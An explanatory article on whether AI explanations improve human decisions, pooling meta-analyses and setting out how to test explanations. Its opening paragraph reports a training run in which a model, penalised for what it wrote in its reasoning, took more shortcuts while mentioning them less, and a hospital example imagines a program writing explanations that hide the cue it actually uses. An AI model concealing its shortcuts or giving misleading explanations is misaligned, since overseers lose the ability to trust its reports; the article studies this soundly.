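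*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run that mistakenly penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably the cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the mistake to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

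A hospital could create the same problem by training a program on doctors' ratings of its explanations. Doctors would give a low rating to an explanation that based a diagnosis on the word "portable" in the corner of an X-ray. The program might learn to write about the patient's lungs instead, while still using the word to make the diagnosis. Developers could catch this by covering the word, but a doctor who saw only the written explanation would have no reason to suspect it.

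## What the pooled studies show, and how explanations should be tested

GPT-4's step-by-step reasons seemed to help radiologists, while written reasons seemed to do nothing for primary care physicians. To find out which result is more typical, researchers can run a meta-analysis, which combines many experiments into an average. Because experiments measure performance in different units, they first convert each result to a standardised effect size:

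$$g\approx\frac{\text{average score with help}-\text{average score without help}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

If people score 70% alone and 75% with an AI, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the effect size is 0.5, which researchers usually call medium.

The result depends on the comparison. Human augmentation is the gain over the same person alone, while human-AI synergy is the gain over the better of the person and the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe experiments by Cabrera and others in which the AI was equally accurate on two tasks:

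| | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI helped people more with the hotel reviews, but they would have done even better by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

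### What explanations add on average

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined nine articles on classification tasks. People who saw an AI's answer with an explanation did better than people working alone (effect size 0.59, 95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.79). They did only slightly better than people who saw the answer without an explanation (0.07, −0.15 to 0.30), and that difference could be due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the AI's answer.

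That second figure rests on 11 comparisons with about 1,000 participants. Two of the comparisons counted a confidence score as an explanation, and the largest gain came from comparing 15 people with 8. The effects varied so widely that Schemmer and colleagues estimate the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. A hospital that added explanations to its own program might therefore see a clear improvement or a clear decline.

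One of the nine articles, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), reported higher accuracy with explanations on one task and lower accuracy on another. When people predicted others' incomes, they were right 64% of the time alone, 70% with the AI's prediction, and 73% with both the prediction and an explanation. When they predicted reoffending, the figures were about 64%, 64% and 60%.

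The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues was much larger, with 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, but it covered AI assistance in general. Augmentation averaged 0.64 and synergy −0.23. Synergy was positive (0.46) where people alone were better than the AI, and negative (−0.54) where the AI was better. Explanations did not significantly affect either outcome, and the paper suggests that researchers focus less on studying them.

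That advice went further than the evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for an effect of explanations by sorting the results by whether the AI gave an explanation. This can mean comparing a study of doctors reading scans with a study of students judging reviews, and the other differences between such studies could easily hide a modest effect of explanations.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, returned to the more direct comparison, using three times as many articles as Schemmer and colleagues. People with an explained AI scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people working alone. They scored 0.09 standard deviations higher (0.01 to 0.16) than people who had AI support without explanations, based on 7,706 participants. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that second difference is about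 one more correct decision in every hundred.

Even that may overstate the benefit. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk and 0.05 in those with a low risk, a gain that could be due to chance. The averages for feature attribution (0.11), similar cases (0.07) and counterfactuals (−0.02) didn't differ significantly.

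Haag left out studies that gave explanations after the decision and measured only accuracy, so an explanation that prevented a few disasters but caused more minor mistakes would have counted as harmful. We therefore can't tell from the average whether explanations are worth having in a task with risk, though the average does make it unreasonable to assume that they help.

### The 2026 update on generative AI

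*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) is a meta-analysis of generative AI. AI agents keep it up to date by searching for papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. A model from a different family rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, although the researchers' own checks were small.

The update covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

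Unlike the 2024 analysis, the update found greater augmentation when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Chance is not the most likely reason for this result. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, but even 25 independent tests of features with no effect would produce at least one p-value this low only about 5% of the time.

A larger problem is that experiments with explanations may differ in other ways from those without. Suppose explanations do nothing, and AI improves performance by 0.8 in decision tasks and 0.3 in creative ones. If decision tasks supply 80% of the results with explanations and 40% of those without, the averages will be 0.70 and 0.50, and explanations will appear to add 0.20. The update found greater augmentation where the AI was stronger than the person, and less among crowdworkers, so differences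 in these features could also affect the comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately. They call the analysis exploratory and say that it doesn't establish causes.

Augmentation also includes the benefit of the AI's answer, so it can't isolate the explanation's effect. The results vary widely, and sampling error accounts for only about 7% of the variation. Smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished.

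The update and Haag's analysis could still both be right. Haag mostly covers explanations such as SHAP charts, which restate information about the case. A language model can add medical knowledge or a worked solution that the user lacks, which could improve their decision. To find out, researchers would have to pool experiments that show the same generative AI answer with and without its explanation. In one such experiment, by Marusich and colleagues, accuracy hardly changed.

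### When people find out whether they were right

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten told participants the right answer (outcome feedback), usually after every case.

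| | Synergy | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |

Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. For example, if the drone operator learns after each diversion whether the wind reading was correct, she may notice that the errors occur near tall buildings and then know to be careful when a message mentions wind.

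The evidence for this is thin, because no study in the set compared people with and without feedback. According to the supplement by Berger and colleagues, only four of the ten papers with feedback included explanations. In the study of income and reoffending, explanations added no reliable benefit beyond the AI's prediction. In the study of beer and book reviews by Bansal and colleagues, they added almost no benefit beyond confidence scores, and the AI was about as accurate as people, which makes synergy easier to achieve. The synergy in these papers is therefore not evidence that explanations produced it.

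Feedback is also harder to get outside the laboratory. Berger and colleagues point out that feedback helps people learn when it is accurate and prompt. A surgeon who turns a patient away never finds out whether the patient would have survived the operation. A drone company can get feedback more easily, because a simulator can show operators the result of each choice within minutes.

### Ratings and substitute tasks that misled

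Measuring decisions is expensive, so researchers often ask users what they think of an explanation, or give them a substitute task such as predicting the AI's output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both methods with photographs of meals.

In the real task, 102 people judged whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. Some had help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In the substitute task, another 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer.

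| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Substitute task: users who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: users who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Results from the substitute task did not show that one explanation was better at exposing the AI's mistakes, and people doing the real task preferred the one that was worse at it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer but can ignore it when making a decision. When they asked 11 people to do the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the explanation that showed similar meals, as people had in the substitute task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention than usual.

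Either kind of explanation raised accuracy in the real task from 68% to 74%. That gain is less certain than it looks because only 19 people saw the AI's answer without an explanation.

Users' ratings have been misleading in other studies too. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when a misleading explanation hid the bias. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident, so a company that surveyed them could have concluded that its explanations were working. But their accuracy was 49.8% before they saw the explanations and 48.8% afterwards.

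### How to run a sound test

To test its deviation reports, a drone company could randomly divide working operators into two groups and have them supervise simulated drones. Both groups would get the same diversions, options, confidence scores and time limits, but only one would get the reasons. A third group could get irrelevant reasons of the same length, because in the hotel review study even random highlighting led people to follow the AI. To measure augmentation and synergy, the company would also need results for operators without the AI and for the AI alone.

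Explanations should be tested with people who do the job, under their normal working conditions. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found too little testing with intended users and many tasks with no realistic context. They want researchers to report how much participants know about the subject, data analysis and AI. All 370 results in the 2024 meta-analysis came from laboratory or online settings, and Berger and colleagues found no studies in which participants had to do several tasks at once, as a drone operator does.

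Some of the AI's advice has to be wrong, at about the rate that users would meet in practice. The meal experiment shows why. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *o* the share of wrong advice that people accept and *u* the share of right advice that they reject, the average loss is

$$e\,o\,C_o+(1-e)\,u\,C_u$$

Suppose accepting wrong advice costs 10 and rejecting right advice costs 1. With the acceptance rates from the experiment, the losses are:

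| AI's error rate | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.09 | 1.44 |
| 5% | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Similar meals are clearly better at the AI's error rate in the experiment, but the advantage disappears when the AI is almost always right. The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI. They might well check it less, so a company can't use this calculation in place of a realistic test.

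Tests with realistic error rates require many decisions. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%, researchers need about 385 pieces of wrong advice in each group. With an error rate of 5%, that means 7,700 decisions per group, or 40 decisions each from more than 190 operators. Longer simulations would reduce the number of operators needed, but decisions by the same person are partly alike, so they provide less information than the same number of decisions by different people.

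Accuracy alone can hide an important change in the kinds of mistakes people make. Schemmer and colleagues describe a study by Carton and others in which people judged whether online comments were toxic. Explanations left accuracy about the same, but people tended to miss more toxic comments and raise fewer false alarms. In the preprint of their 2024 paper, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that combine the expected harm from different errors. They point out that a person who prevents rare disasters may be worth keeping in a process even when the AI is more accurate on average. Researchers should decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake before they see the results, or they could choose the weights that favour their explanation.

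The drone company would score each group by its total losses from crashes, needless landings and late parcels, and record how long each decision took. Questionnaires and prediction tasks could still help it learn why an explanation failed. The company could also tell half of the operators in each group how every diversion turned out, to test whether explanations work better when operators can learn from their mistakes.
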